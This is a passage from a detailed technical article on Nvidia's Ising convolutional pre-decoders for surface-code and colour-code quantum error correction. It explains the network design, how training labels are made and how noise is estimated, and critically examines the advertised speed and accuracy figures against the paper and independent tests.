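Here dᵢ,ₖ is the original detection event at check i in round k, and rᵢ,ₖ is what remains. The term cᵢ,ₖ is 1 if the accepted data-qubit corrections for that round change the check's outcome, and mᵢ,ₖ is 1 if the network marked the check as misread. The m term appears twice because a misreading causes one event in its own round and another in the next. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or, the operation used earlier to compare two rounds.

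Only the event at check D in round 5 goes on to PyMatching. Suppose PyMatching matches it to the edge of the patch, which amounts to a flip of qubit 5.

The program needs to know whether the errors have changed the logical qubit. To read out a 0 or 1, the hardware measures the data qubits and checks whether an odd or even number of those in one column are in state 1. Suppose that column contains qubit 2. The network has found one flip in the column, so its logical result S₁ is 1. PyMatching has found none there, so its result S₂ is 0. The software combines them:

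S = S₁ ⊕ S₂ = 1

The errors have therefore flipped the logical reading, so the software flips it back. If each stage had found one flip in the column, the two flips would have cancelled and S would be 0.

If the network "corrects" a qubit that had no error, the formula adds new detection events at the neighbouring checks, and PyMatching can undo the mistake. But a wrong correction can also join up with real errors to form a longer chain, which PyMatching may then complete in the wrong direction, causing a logical error.

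This is also why the network cannot work alone. NVIDIA's *Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Fast* (2026), the documentation for the smaller model, states that the model's output by itself "is not a logical correction". The network can still work with other global decoders, because it passes on only a smaller set of ordinary detection events and one logical result.

### Four channels in, four channels out

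The network receives each block as a three-dimensional grid, with two dimensions for the patch and one for time. A distance-d patch measured for d rounds gives d × d × d cells, and each cell holds four numbers, one per channel.

Two channels hold the detection events, one for phase checks and one for flip checks. The checks sit between the data qubits, so the software assigns each check to the cell of a neighbouring data qubit. If a check covers a square, the software uses the square's top-left qubit for a phase check and its top-right qubit for a flip check.

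The other two channels describe the geometry. A cell contains 1 for a check on four data qubits, 0.5 for an edge check on two, and 0 if it holds no check of that type. In the distance-5 patch, each type has 12 checks spread over 25 cells. Without the geometry channels, a 0 in the event channel could mean either that a check's outcome had not changed or that the cell had no check. These channels also let the network recognise the edges of the patch, where a single error may cause only one detection event.

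The geometry channels can change in the first and last rounds. If an experiment starts with the logical qubit in state 0, the phase checks give random results in the first round, and there is nothing to compare them with. So the software sets the geometry values for those checks to zero in that round.

The output has the same shape as the input. Two channels give the probability that each data qubit has had a phase error or a flip since the previous round. The other two give the probability that each phase check or flip check was misread.

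### Why a small patch is enough for training

Each layer of the network is a three-dimensional convolution. It moves a window three cells wide in every direction across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers in the window by a set of learned weights, called a filter, then adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The first layer has 128 filters, so it turns the four input channels into 128 new ones. Some filters might respond to two neighbouring events in one round, and others to the same check changing twice in a row. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones, and the last layer reduces the 128 channels to the four outputs.

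The weights are the same at every position, so the number of weights does not depend on the size of the grid. A fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every pair of input and output numbers, would need about 8.5 million weights to map a 9 × 9 × 9 block to an output of the same size. For a 31 × 31 × 31 block it would need 14 billion, and the weights trained on the smaller block could not be reused.

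Sharing weights works because the physics is also the same from place to place. In Nvidia's simulations, a flip in the middle of a distance-31 patch produces the same local events as one in the middle of a distance-9 patch, so the network can learn on the small patch and run on the large one. According to NVIDIA's *Ising Decoding*, the guide to the company's decoder software, users can change the code distance or the number of rounds without retraining. Nvidia's published models assume, however, that every operation of a given type has the same error rate across the chip, which isn't true of a real chip with a few bad qubits.

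### The receptive field

A single layer can combine information only from neighbouring cells. Each further layer extends the reach by one cell in every direction, because it combines results that already cover a window of their own. The total width of the input that can affect one output is the receptive field:

R = 1 + Σ (kernel size − 1)

The sum runs over the layers, and the kernel size is the width of each layer's window. The Fast model has four layers with windows three cells wide, so R = 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. The Accurate model has six such layers, so R = 1 + 6 × 2 = 13. Each output of Fast can therefore depend on events up to four cells or rounds away, and each output of Accurate on events up to six away.

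| | Fast | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 6 |
| Receptive field | 9 | 13 |
| Parameters in the first layer | 13,952 | 13,952 |
| Parameters in the middle layers | 2 × 442,496 | 4 × 442,496 |
| Parameters in the last layer | 13,828 | 13,828 |
| Total parameters | 912,772 | 1,797,764 |

Nearly all the parameters are in the middle layers, where each of 128 filters covers 27 cells in each of 128 channels. Chamberland and colleagues give the total number of parameters for Fast as 912,272, which seems to be a misprint.

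The researchers also tried widening the windows instead of adding layers. Four layers with windows five cells wide have a receptive field of 17 and 4.2 million parameters. Eight layers with the usual windows would have the same receptive field with only about 2.7 million parameters. The wider windows also slowed the network more than extra layers did, so both published models use narrow ones.

Even these networks may be larger than necessary. Each middle layer combines all 128 channels over a full 3 × 3 × 3 window, although many errors spread only in space or only in time. Gao and colleagues replaced these layers with blocks that process space and time partly separately. Their network has 0.66 million parameters and the same receptive field as Accurate, and in their simulations it was about as accurate as that model at moderate and large code distances.

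### Chains longer than the field

Suppose ten data qubits in a row flip in the same round, producing two detection events ten cells apart. The Fast model's receptive field is only nine cells wide, so each of its outputs can depend on at most one of the two events. One event alone doesn't indicate which direction the chain runs, so the model will probably give no correction a probability above 0.5, and both events will go to PyMatching.

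The Accurate model can do slightly better, but only its outputs near the middle of the chain depend on both events. If the network corrected only the middle qubits, it would break the chain into two shorter ones and create two new events at the break. PyMatching would still have to correct those shorter chains.

A network can reliably work out a whole chain only if every qubit in it is within reach of both ends. That limits Fast to chains of about four qubits and Accurate to about six, both well below the full receptive field.

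These limits rarely matter for speed, because long chains are rare. The probability of a chain of k errors falls roughly as pᵏ, so most detection events come from chains of one or two errors. But the limits matter for accuracy, because logical errors in a large code come from long chains. A deeper network can correct more long chains, but it takes longer to run.

### Earlier pre-decoders

The idea of a local neural network followed by a global decoder is older than Ising. In 2022 Chamberland and a different group of co-authors built local decoders from three-dimensional convolutions that could also work on surface codes of any size. *Fully convolutional 3D neural network decoders for surface codes* (Gicev, Hollenberg and Usman, 2025) also uses repeated convolutional layers to exploit the code's repeating structure, with PyMatching as the global decoder. Other researchers have replaced the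 neural network in the first stage with belief propagation, a conventional algorithm that passes probabilities between neighbouring checks and qubits.

The 2022 decoder had trouble assigning corrections to the right round. Suppose a qubit flips so late in round 3 that its neighbouring checks A and B detect it only in round 4. If the network corrects the right qubit but assigns the correction to round 3, it creates events at A and B in round 3 and leaves the original two in round 4, so there are now four events instead of two. They form "vertical pairs", in which the same check has events in consecutive rounds.

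Chamberland's earlier group removed these pairs after the network had run. One method, syndrome collapse, eliminated many of them and made the global decoder's problem smaller. Another, vertical cleanup, deleted all local vertical pairs before global decoding. But a real misreading also produces a vertical pair, so it is better to avoid creating false ones. The Ising pre-decoder has separate outputs for misread checks, and Nvidia put much of its work into creating training labels that place each error in the right round.

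### Making the training labels

Nvidia trains the network on blocks of detection events paired with the errors that caused them. A real QPU cannot supply these pairs, because measuring the data qubits in every round to find their errors would destroy the encoded state. The pairs come from simulation instead, where the software generates the errors and can record them. Turning those errors into good labels takes three further steps.

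The software first separates measurement errors from data errors. It runs the simulated faults of one round through the checks and records which outcomes change. It then runs the data errors left at the end of that round through another round with no new faults and records the changes again. A data error present from the start changes the same checks both times, so it cancels out when the software combines the two records by exclusive-or. A measurement error appears only in the first record, so it remains and becomes a measurement label.

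This method also handles the diagonal errors that occur partway through a round. Suppose a data qubit flips after interacting with check B but before interacting with check A. Only A changes in the first record, while both A and B change in the second. The records differ at B, so the label combines a flip of the data qubit with a misreading of B. Together these account for the actual events, A in this round and B in the next.

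Next, the software defers any fault that doesn't affect the checks in its own round. If a data qubit flips while the hardware is reading out the check qubits, the checks cannot detect it until the next round. The software moves the error to the start of that round, so the label falls in the same round as the events. This prevents the timing mistake that causes the false vertical pairs.

A Y error combines a bit flip and a phase error, which the checks may detect in different rounds, so the software tracks the two parts separately. When an error affects a data qubit and a check qubit together, the software uses a table of rules to decide how to split it.

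The last step is to choose one standard form for each set of equivalent errors. Flipping all four data qubits around a phase check changes neither the logical qubit nor the outcome of any check. Flipping the two on the left is therefore equivalent to flipping the two on the right, and both produce the same detection events. If half the training examples were labelled "left" and half "right", the network would learn to give each pair a probability of about 50%, and the threshold would accept either both pairs or neither. Accepting both would flip all four qubits and leave the error uncorrected.

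Chamberland and colleagues avoid this with fixed rules. Around a phase check, the rules replace the left-hand pair of flips with the right-hand pair, and the bottom pair with the top pair. They replace three flips with the one flip that has the same effect, and they remove all the flips when there are four. The software applies rules like these across the patch until nothing changes.

Errors in different rounds can also be equivalent. A label might contain a flip in round 3 together with misreadings of both neighbouring checks, which hide the flip until round 4. A flip in round 4 with no misreadings produces the same events and needs one entry in the label instead of three. The software makes substitutions like this when they reduce the number of entries. It then reapplies the rules for each round, since the substitutions may have created new pairs that these rules can simplify.

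Chamberland and colleagues also developed a version of the time rule for pairs of data errors, but left it out of the final training because the simpler version gave better results.

### Training on billions of simulated blocks

During training, the software compares the network's probability ŷ for each possible error with the label y, which is 1 if the error occurred and 0 if it did not. It adjusts the weights to reduce the total of

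−y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

over every output. This penalises confident mistakes most heavily. One block for the Fast model has 4 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 2,916 outputs, and one for Accurate has 8,788.

Nvidia trained each network on blocks as wide as its receptive field, 9 × 9 × 9 for Fast and 13 × 13 × 13 for Accurate. Larger blocks did not help, and smaller ones made the network worse on large codes. This makes sense because the Fast model's receptive field fits entirely inside a 9 × 9 × 9 block only when centered on the middle cell. In a smaller block, every field would extend past an edge, so the network would never train on conditions like those in the interior of a large patch.

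The full training run used eight GPUs and 67,108,864 simulated blocks per epoch for 100 epochs, or about 6.7 billion blocks in total. Nvidia lists 6.3 billion in its model documentation without explaining the difference. The software discards each block after use, so each epoch uses new data instead of repeating the same set. Nvidia warns in its software guide that using fewer blocks per epoch gives worse results.

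The simulations used a physical error rate of 0.006, just below the surface code's threshold. At a rate of 0.0001, most cells would contain nothing to learn from, and training would be slow. If a laboratory enters its own lower error rates, the software multiplies them all by the same factor so that the largest becomes 0.006 and the ratios between them stay the same. Nvidia says training at these higher rates works better than training directly on sparse data. The software still tests the finished network at the original rates.

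The drawback is that the network is trained mostly on noisier conditions than those in which people hope to use it. When errors are less frequent, the same detection events may have a different most likely cause. Chamberland and colleagues acknowledge that their smallest model can do slightly worse than PyMatching alone at low error rates, and they suggest further training at those rates. They also note that the failures that matter most in large codes come from rare patterns that hardly appear in the training data. Simulating more blocks is an inefficient way to find those patterns, so they propose collecting examples of them for additional training.

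### Estimating the noise from the syndrome

PyMatching sets its weights from a noise model, which may be wrong or out of date on real hardware. Chamberland and colleagues therefore built a separate network, with about 1.26 million parameters, that estimates the error probabilities from detection events alone but does not correct errors. Because the network needs only data the machine already produces, a laboratory could in principle update its decoder without stopping to measure each operation.

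The network estimates 25 probabilities:

- two for errors in preparing a qubit, one for each kind of starting state
- two for measurement errors, one for each kind of measurement
- three for X, Y and Z errors on qubits that are idle while gates act on others
- three for the same errors on data qubits that are idle while the hardware resets and measures the check qubits
- fifteen for the possible combinations of errors after a two-qubit gate

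The network takes as input a pair of consecutive rounds from the middle of an experiment. Two-dimensional convolutional layers pick out local patterns, such as the same check changing twice in a row, which happens often if misreadings are common. The network then averages the results over the whole patch, which leaves 128 numbers for any code distance. A few more layers convert these into estimates of the 25 probabilities. One pair of rounds contains little information, so the network averages its estimates over thousands of pairs.

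Formulas then convert the 25 probabilities into the chance of each error in the matching problem. Several faults can cause the same pair of detection events, and two of them at once cancel out. If their probabilities are P₁ and P₂, the chance that the pair appears is

P = P₁ + P₂ − 2P₁P₂

Each kind of check has only 18 types of these connections in the interior and at the edges of the patch, and their formulas are the same at every distance from 5 upwards. Correlated matching needs another 43 formulas for errors that affect two connections at once. Nvidia trained the network to get the resulting probabilities right, rather than the 25 inputs, because different sets of inputs can lead to the same weights.

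Chamberland and colleagues tested the network on simulated detection events that had not gone through a pre-decoder. With uncorrelated PyMatching, the estimated weights gave an only slightly higher logical error rate than weights based on the true noise. A higher rate was expected because the true probabilities are the best possible input for this method. With correlated PyMatching, the estimated weights gave a lower error rate than the true ones. According to the researchers, this is because correlated matching is an approximation whose second pass depends on the result of its first, and slightly wrong probabilities can lead to a more useful first pass.

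This result is promising for laboratories that do not know their noise precisely, but the simulated noise came from the same 25-parameter family that the network had trained on. A single set of 25 parameters cannot represent one bad qubit or crosstalk between distant qubits.

Using the network's new weights in PyMatching after pre-decoding slightly raised the logical error rate. The researchers had expected the new weights to help here too, because the pre-decoder removes most of the easy errors and the events that reach PyMatching no longer follow the original noise model.

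The likely reason is the length of the errors the pre-decoder leaves behind. Nearly all those that caused a logical error were chains covering more than half the width of the patch. As with the three flips in a line of five described earlier, PyMatching selects the shorter explanation, which completes a logical error. Modest changes to the weights do not alter that choice.

Chamberland and colleagues instead needed a better pre-decoder to beat correlated PyMatching. They built one with a receptive field of 17 and 42.6 million parameters, about 24 times as many as Accurate, and trained it with four times as many GPUs for four times as many epochs. The test of noise learning after pre-decoding used a model with 7.1 million parameters. Fast and Accurate leave more errors behind than that model, so new weights might help them a little, but the researchers did not test this.

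## What "2.5x faster and 3x more accurate" measures

Nvidia qualified both of its performance figures for the decoders with "up to" in its launch announcement. Another Nvidia page omits the qualifier and advertises a "2.5x improvement in speed and 3x improvement in accuracy" without naming a model, a code distance or an error rate. The two figures come from different models at different code distances.

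Both compare PyMatching alone with the full pipeline of pre-decoder and PyMatching. The speed figure is PyMatching's decoding time divided by the pipeline's. The accuracy figure is PyMatching's logical error rate divided by the pipeline's, so "1.5x more accurate" means two thirds as many logical errors. A value below 1 means that the pre-decoder made things worse. In its technical launch post, Nvidia gave these results:

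| Pre-decoder | Code distance | Physical error rate | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 13 | 0.003 | 2.5x | 1.11x |
| Accurate | 13 | 0.003 | 2.25x | 1.53x |
| Accurate | 31 | 0.003 | Not given | 3x |

The model that is 2.5 times as fast removes only about 10% of the logical errors. The threefold improvement in accuracy requires the other model and a patch of 1,921 physical qubits, compared with 337 at distance 13.

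### The threefold figure is an extrapolation

Chamberland and colleagues give the accuracy factor for Accurate at distance 31 and p = 0.003 as 3.02x, and mark it as extrapolated. The formula they fitted to PyMatching's results gives a logical error rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at this setting, or about three errors in a hundred million trials. They simulated distance 31 only near the threshold, and presumably extended the trend from there to lower error rates.

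The extrapolation to distance 31 probably overstates the model's accuracy advantage. At distance 21, which has simulated results at both error rates, the advantage of Accurate shrinks from 2.28x at p = 0.006 to 1.31x at p = 0.003. At distance 31, it supposedly shrinks only from 3.21x to 3.02x. The numbers for Fast look even less plausible. At p = 0.003, its accuracy factor falls with each increase in distance, from 1.43x at distance 5 to 0.70x at distance 21, but the extrapolated value at distance 31 jumps to 1.37x.

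The 3.21x figure comes from simulation at p = 0.006, so "up to 3x" is defensible if the physical error rate is twice the one Nvidia quoted.

Nvidia's documentation for the Fast model is harder to defend. Nvidia states there that the model reduces logical errors by at least 2x, and by up to 4x at distance 31, but the best result for this model in the paper is 1.44x. The documentation's figures look more like those of a 7.1-million-parameter network that the researchers also tested, which reduced logical errors by 2.08x at distance 13 and 4.66x at distance 31 for p = 0.006. That network is not one of the two surface-code models Nvidia released.

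### Slower than PyMatching at the advertised setting

The paper also reports timings for distance 13 and p = 0.003, the setting used for the 2.5x claim. Its models 1 and 4 have the same designs as Fast and Accurate, and Nvidia uses the same model numbers for the two released models in its software guide.

PyMatching alone takes 3.38 microseconds per round. After Fast removes most of the detection events, PyMatching takes only 1.32 microseconds, but Fast itself takes 2.397. The total is 3.717 microseconds, so the pipeline runs at 3.38 / 3.717 = 0.91 times the speed of PyMatching alone. It also makes about 10% more logical errors. Accurate reduces logical errors by a factor of 1.32 here, but its pipeline runs at only 0.76 times the speed of PyMatching alone.

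The results are much better at larger distances and higher error rates. An asterisk marks an extrapolated value.

| Distance | p | Fast: speed | Fast: accuracy | Accurate: speed | Accurate: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.003 | 0.91x | 0.91x | 0.76x | 1.32x |
| 13 | 0.006 | 1.83x | 1.27x | 1.72x | 1.76x |
| 21 | 0.003 | 1.88x | 0.70x | 1.76x | 1.31x |
| 21 | 0.006 | 2.27x | 1.33x | 2.50x | 2.28x |
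| 31 | 0.003 | 1.98x | 1.37x* | 1.97x | 3.02x* |
| 31 | 0.006 | 2.75x | 1.44x | 3.42x | 3.21x |

Accurate looks like the better choice for most users. At distance 21 and above, it roughly matches or beats Fast's speed because it leaves less work for PyMatching, and it makes fewer logical errors at every setting in the table.

### Why the launch figures are higher

The paper and the launch posts describe different tests. For the paper, the researchers timed a single block of 13 rounds. The launch figures come from runs of 104 rounds, in which the network used 16-bit numbers (FP16) rather than the paper's 8-bit ones (FP8). Nvidia reported 2.1 microseconds per round for the pipeline with Fast and 2.3 with Accurate.

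A GPU processes longer runs more efficiently. In the paper, Fast takes about 31 microseconds to process a 13 × 13 × 13 block and about 39 for a 21 × 21 × 21 block, which has more than four times as many cells. Processing two of the smaller blocks together takes no longer than processing one. So most of the 31 microseconds is either fixed overhead or time when much of the GPU is idle. A run of 104 rounds spreads the overhead over eight times as many rounds as a 13-round run, which more than makes up for the slower number format.

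Nvidia's documentation for a streaming benchmark, *AI Predecoder with CUDA-Q Realtime*, includes an example of such a run, with a mean of 215.5 microseconds for 104 rounds, or 2.07 per round. PyMatching accounts for 75.6 microseconds of the total, which leaves about 1.35 per round for the network and all other overhead, compared with 2.4 for the network alone in the paper.

A faster pipeline explains only part of the gap. PyMatching also took longer than the 3.38 microseconds per round reported in the paper. If 2.1 microseconds per round is 2.5 times as fast as PyMatching, PyMatching took about 5.2. The figures for Accurate imply the same baseline, and an example in Nvidia's software guide confirms it. In that example, PyMatching alone took 543.9 microseconds to decode 104 rounds at distance 13 and p = 0.003, or 5.23 microseconds per round.

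The 2.5x for Fast therefore breaks down as follows:

0.91 × (3.717 / 2.1) × (5.25 / 3.38) ≈ 2.5

The first factor is the paper's result. The second, about 1.77, comes from the faster pipeline, and the third, about 1.55, from the slower baseline. With the paper's baseline, the launch pipeline with Fast would be 1.6 times as fast as PyMatching, and the one with Accurate would be about 1.45 times as fast.

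It is unclear why PyMatching took 55% longer per round. Its running time should be almost proportional to the number of rounds at this error rate. A graph eight times as large may fit less well in the processor's fast memory, or the two tests may have called the program differently. Nvidia does not address the difference in its launch posts.

Both baselines also look slow next to Higgott and Gidney's result of less than one microsecond per round at distance 17 and p = 0.001. A distance-13 patch has 58% as many checks, and p = 0.003 produces about three times as many errors per check, so simple scaling gives less than about 1.8 microseconds per round. The estimate is crude because the processors and noise details differ, and matching slows somewhat as errors become denser. But it suggests a faster CPU core could remove much of the advantage at this setting.

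The accuracy figures also differ. For the same distance and error rate, they are 1.11x for Fast and 1.53x for Accurate in the launch post, but 0.91x and 1.32x in the paper. The longer runs may improve accuracy because a smaller share of their rounds is near the start or end, where the network has less context. The released models may also come from a different training run, which would be consistent with the different numbers of training blocks Nvidia lists for them.

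Nvidia's descriptions leave the noise model unclear. Its product page refers to SI1000, a standard noise model for superconducting hardware in which some operations fail much more often than others. Its software guide says the published models target uniform depolarising noise, in which different operations have similar error rates. The example that reproduces the slow baseline uses the simple noise setting, so SI1000 is unlikely to explain the timings, but it could affect the accuracy.

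The streaming example recorded 108 logical errors in about 60,000 decoding requests, which is too few to assess accuracy. If the benchmark replayed a set of 10,000 samples about six times, as in the documentation's illustration, only about 18 of those errors were distinct.

### Where the gain is clear

At distance 31 and p = 0.006, PyMatching alone takes 91.06 microseconds per round. Adding the Accurate model takes 3.774 microseconds but reduces PyMatching's time to 22.86, for a total of 26.63 microseconds. The combined pipeline is 3.42 times as fast as PyMatching alone and makes 3.21 times fewer logical errors, so the same model exceeds both headline figures at the same setting.

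The speed-up grows because the network's running time hardly changes while the time it saves increases. The network does the same arithmetic however many errors there are, while PyMatching's time roughly triples in these tests when p doubles. At distance 13 and p = 0.003, running Fast takes 2.4 microseconds per round and saves 2.1. At distance 31 and p = 0.006, running Accurate takes 3.8 microseconds per round and saves 68.

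The speed-up could not exceed 4.0x, however, because PyMatching would still need 22.86 microseconds even if Accurate took no time. In the streaming example, the pre-decoder cut the average number of detection events 58-fold, from 931 to 16, but PyMatching's time was only about seven times shorter than in the separate baseline example. The time saved was less than proportional to the reduction in events, and far below the cubic reduction Chamberland and colleagues cite for matching, presumably because reading the input and setting up the problem take time however few events remain.

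The accuracy gain grows with distance for a different reason. At p = 0.006, the factor for Accurate rises from 1.44x at distance 5 to 3.21x at distance 31, about 6% each time distance increases by two. A decoder with a slightly higher threshold would show this pattern, because its advantage multiplies with every increase in distance. A likely source of that advantage is that the network processes flip checks and phase checks together, so it can recognise Y errors that uncorrelated PyMatching treats as two unrelated events.

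The qubit savings at this error rate are large. If the fitted formula holds that far, PyMatching alone would need a distance of about 39, or 3,041 physical qubits, to match Accurate's performance with 1,921. At p = 0.003, increasing the distance by two cuts logical errors by a factor of about 2.7, so even a real threefold improvement would reduce the required distance by only two.

But few people would want to run a computer at p = 0.006. By the same formula, a distance-31 patch decoded with PyMatching then has a logical error rate of about 0.2%. Dividing this by 3.21 gives about 0.065%, or one error in about 1,500, from nearly 2,000 qubits. Useful programs need error rates many orders of magnitude lower, so they need better hardware. On better hardware, PyMatching is faster and the pre-decoder helps less. Chamberland and colleagues argue that early fault-tolerant machines will have relatively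 high error rates and will use distances of 21 or more. That is the best case for Ising, but the lowest error rate in their timings is p = 0.003, so they don't cover p = 0.001, the rate Nvidia gives for the best processors today.

### Against the more accurate version of PyMatching

All the results so far use uncorrelated PyMatching as the baseline. Correlated PyMatching makes fewer logical errors but takes about three times as long at the settings in the table, and sometimes more than four times.

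All five of the smaller networks in the paper, including Fast and Accurate, increase correlated PyMatching's logical error rate when they run before it, because they leave behind long chains of errors that neither version of PyMatching can correct.

The network with 42.6 million parameters does better. Combined with correlated PyMatching, it lowered the logical error rate at distances 5, 9 and 13 for every physical error rate tested. From distance 17 upwards, the logical error rate was slightly higher than with correlated PyMatching alone, and the gap widened as the physical error rate fell.

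This larger network is also slow. At distance 13 it needs about 11 microseconds per round, judging from the total times. The pipeline runs at 0.66x the speed of correlated PyMatching at p = 0.003 and 1.38x at p = 0.006. At distance 31 the speed-ups are 2.21x and 3.54x, but the pipeline is less accurate. Of the settings with a total time, only distance 13 at p = 0.006 improves both speed and accuracy.

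The results are more favourable when a pre-decoder with uncorrelated PyMatching is compared with correlated PyMatching alone. At p = 0.006, the 7.1-million-parameter network with uncorrelated matching is faster and more accurate than correlated matching at distances of 13 and above. It takes 6.7 microseconds per round at distance 13, compared with 21.5 for correlated matching, and 29.8 microseconds at distance 31, compared with 270.8.

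The released Accurate model is even faster at these settings. With uncorrelated PyMatching, it takes 4.5 microseconds per round at distance 13 and p = 0.003, about half as long as correlated PyMatching. The paper has no table comparing the accuracy of these two options, but the model may suit a laboratory that finds uncorrelated matching too inaccurate and correlated matching too slow.

### What the timings leave out

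Nvidia's tests use only simulated noise. In the paper's simulations, each two-qubit gate failed with probability p, each idle qubit had an error with probability p, and preparation and measurement each failed with probability 2p/3. These rates were the same everywhere on the chip, and there was no drift, crosstalk or leakage into higher energy levels.

The networks ran on a GB300, one of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre GPUs, while PyMatching ran on a Grace CPU. This comparison measures how much time a laboratory can save by adding a GPU, but not whether the GPU is the best use of its money. More CPU cores would also speed up decoding, because PyMatching can decode separate blocks in parallel.

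The paper's comparison of parallel hardware has the same limitation. At distance 13 and p = 0.006, Chamberland and colleagues calculate that PyMatching alone needs eight parallel decoders to avoid a backlog, while a pipeline with a variant of Fast needs five. If each GPU processes two blocks at once, the pipeline needs 3.2 times fewer decoders than PyMatching alone. But each PyMatching decoder is only a CPU process, while each decoder in the pipeline also needs a GPU.

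The variant in that calculation uses ReLU, a simpler activation function (the non-linear step between layers) than the released models use. ReLU makes the network faster but less accurate. At p = 0.006, the variant is only 1.01x as accurate as PyMatching at distance 13 and 0.85x as accurate at distance 31.

The researchers also excluded data transfer time. They switched off transfers between the GPU and its host computer during the timing runs, and ignored transfers over NVQLink, Nvidia's link between quantum processors and GPUs, because they estimated that these would be negligible. The streaming benchmark is more realistic because it measures the whole time from submitting a block to receiving an answer, though a program still stands in for the quantum processor by feeding in stored data.

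The published streaming example also places only a light load on the pipeline. It submits a block of 104 rounds every 2,000 microseconds, or about one round every 19 microseconds. A superconducting processor that completes a round every microsecond would produce the same block in 104 microseconds. The example shows how quickly the pipeline responds under a light load, but not whether it can keep up with such a processor.

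Nvidia's most impressive timing, 0.11 microseconds per round, is a projection. Nvidia's launch post gives this figure for the Fast model running on 13 GPUs at distance 13. The calculation assumes that 1,000 rounds are split into blocks of 39 and decoded in two stages, with 13 blocks in parallel at each stage. If each stage takes about 55 microseconds, 1,000 rounds take about 110 microseconds, or 0.11 microseconds per round.

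This covers only the pre-decoder. PyMatching must still process what remains, which at p = 0.003 takes 1.32 microseconds per round, or about 51 microseconds for a block of 39 rounds. With 13 CPU processes in parallel, PyMatching would add about 0.10 microseconds per round, bringing the total for both stages to 0.21. PyMatching without the pre-decoder would take about 0.26 in the same scheme. Most of the speed therefore comes from decoding 13 blocks at once, and the 13 GPUs add little at this setting.

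### Independent tests

The Picasso Lab at the University of California, San Diego, tested an Ising network on the surface code at distance 9. According to Quantum Computing Report, the network reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 1.66 and made PyMatching up to 2.12 times as fast. The error reduction equals the paper's figure for Accurate at distance 9 and p = 0.006, which suggests that the lab reproduced that result. The speed figure covers only the PyMatching stage. Fast speeds up that stage by 2.6x at distance 13 and p = 0.003, but the whole pipeline is slower there.

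The only published test on hardware data appears to be an unfavourable one. *A Sim-to-Real Study of Surface-Code Decoder Benchmarking* (Manor, Erhili and Jebbouri, 2026) used public recordings from Willow, Google's 105-qubit superconducting processor. Google had run surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on it, repeating each experiment 50,000 times. Manor and colleagues decoded the recordings with both Ising models and several other decoders, including PyMatching.

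In 278 of 280 evaluations, some other decoder was at least as good as Ising in both speed and accuracy. At distance 7, the pipeline with Fast had a logical error rate of 2.69% per round and took 5.09 milliseconds per run, compared with 0.37% and 0.017 milliseconds for PyMatching alone. The other decoders made fewer errors as the code grew, as expected on a processor below the threshold, but Ising's error rate nearly doubled between distance 3 and distance 7.

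The timings are weak evidence about Nvidia's claims because Manor and colleagues ran everything on CPUs, which Nvidia does not recommend for production use. A GPU would greatly narrow the gap but perhaps not close it for single blocks at these distances. In the paper, Fast takes about 31 microseconds even for the smallest block timed on a GPU, while PyMatching's median on the Willow data was 17 microseconds for a whole run.

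Unusual noise in the hardware does not explain the poor accuracy well either. Manor and colleagues also tested the decoders on four kinds of simulated noise, and Ising's error rate rose with distance on all of them. Two of the simulations were fitted to Willow's data, and in a direct comparison at distance 7, Ising did slightly worse on those than on the real recordings.

The codes were also smaller than the networks' receptive fields, but that cannot be the whole explanation either, since both models improved on PyMatching at distance 5 in Nvidia's simulations. In an example run in Nvidia's software guide, Fast reduced the logical error rate at distance 7 from 0.002678 to 0.002285, about 15%. Nvidia warns against treating its timings as a benchmark.

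The most likely cause is a mismatch between the two layouts. Willow runs a variant of the surface code called XZZX, in which each check tests for a mix of flips and phase errors. Nvidia trained Ising on the standard version, where each check tests for only one of the two. Manor and colleagues wrote an adapter that rearranges Willow's detection events onto the standard grid, and they suggest this mapping carries a penalty that grows with the size of the patch.

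Ising made 10.6 times as many errors per round as PyMatching in runs of 10 rounds, but only 3.2 times as many in runs of 70. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from a source that adds a fixed amount of error per run, rather than from the noise that builds up with each round.

The results also depended heavily on how the adapter oriented the grid. Of the four orientations, only one worked both for experiments that start in a 0 or 1 state and for those that start in a superposition. Another cut the error rate for the superposition experiments by about a third, to twice PyMatching's, but did no better than guessing on the others. Ising did worse than PyMatching in all four, so choosing a different orientation would not have reversed the result.

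The study does show that a laboratory cannot expect an improvement just from attaching the released models to a processor with a different layout. It does not test Nvidia's claims for distances of 13 and above, because a distance-13 patch needs more than three times as many qubits as Willow has. A smaller test on the right layout is already possible because Nvidia's software accepts recorded detection events. Any group that runs the standard surface code could compare Ising with PyMatching on its own data without connecting a GPU to the processor.

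## Decoders for other codes, and competing decoders

The Ising networks for the surface code depend on one arrangement of checks, so a laboratory using a different code needs a different network. In July 2026 Nvidia released a network for the colour code.

### Why colour codes are attractive, and hard to decode

A triangular colour code has its data qubits at the corners of the tiles in a triangular patch of honeycomb. Each tile is red, green or blue, and no two neighbouring tiles share a colour. Every tile has a flip check and a phase check, each covering six data qubits in the interior or four at the edge. Including the check qubits, a patch of distance d has (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits, which is 37 at distance 5, compared with 49 for the surface code.

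The main advantage of colour codes is simpler computation. Apart from T gates, a program consists mostly of Clifford gates, which include flips, quarter-turns of phase and the two-qubit gate that entangles qubits. In a colour code, the hardware can perform every logical Clifford gate by acting on each physical qubit of a patch separately, so an error on one cannot spread to the rest. A surface code needs more elaborate procedures for some of these gates, and T gates still require many resources in both codes. According to *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for color codes* (2026), Nvidia's paper on the new network, colour codes also avoid some awkward layouts that surface codes need for measurements on logical qubits.

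Colour codes are harder to decode than surface codes because of the third colour. A flip inside a surface code sets off two flip checks, and matching represents it as a line between them. A flip inside a colour code sets off three, one of each colour, so a single line can't represent it. Chromobius, the open-source decoder that Nvidia uses as its baseline, gets round this by leaving out one colour at a time. Without the blue checks, for instance, each flip sets off only a red check and a green one. Chromobius joins the three two-colour problems together and runs matching on the result.

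This makes decoding slower and less accurate. At distance 13 and p = 0.003, Chromobius takes 36.7 microseconds per round, about 11 times as long as PyMatching on a surface code of the same distance. Its logical error rate falls only as about p^(3d/7), while an ideal decoder's would fall as p^((d+1)/2). At distance 31, roughly 13 badly placed errors can therefore make Chromobius fail, although the code can correct any 15.

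### What Nvidia changed in the network

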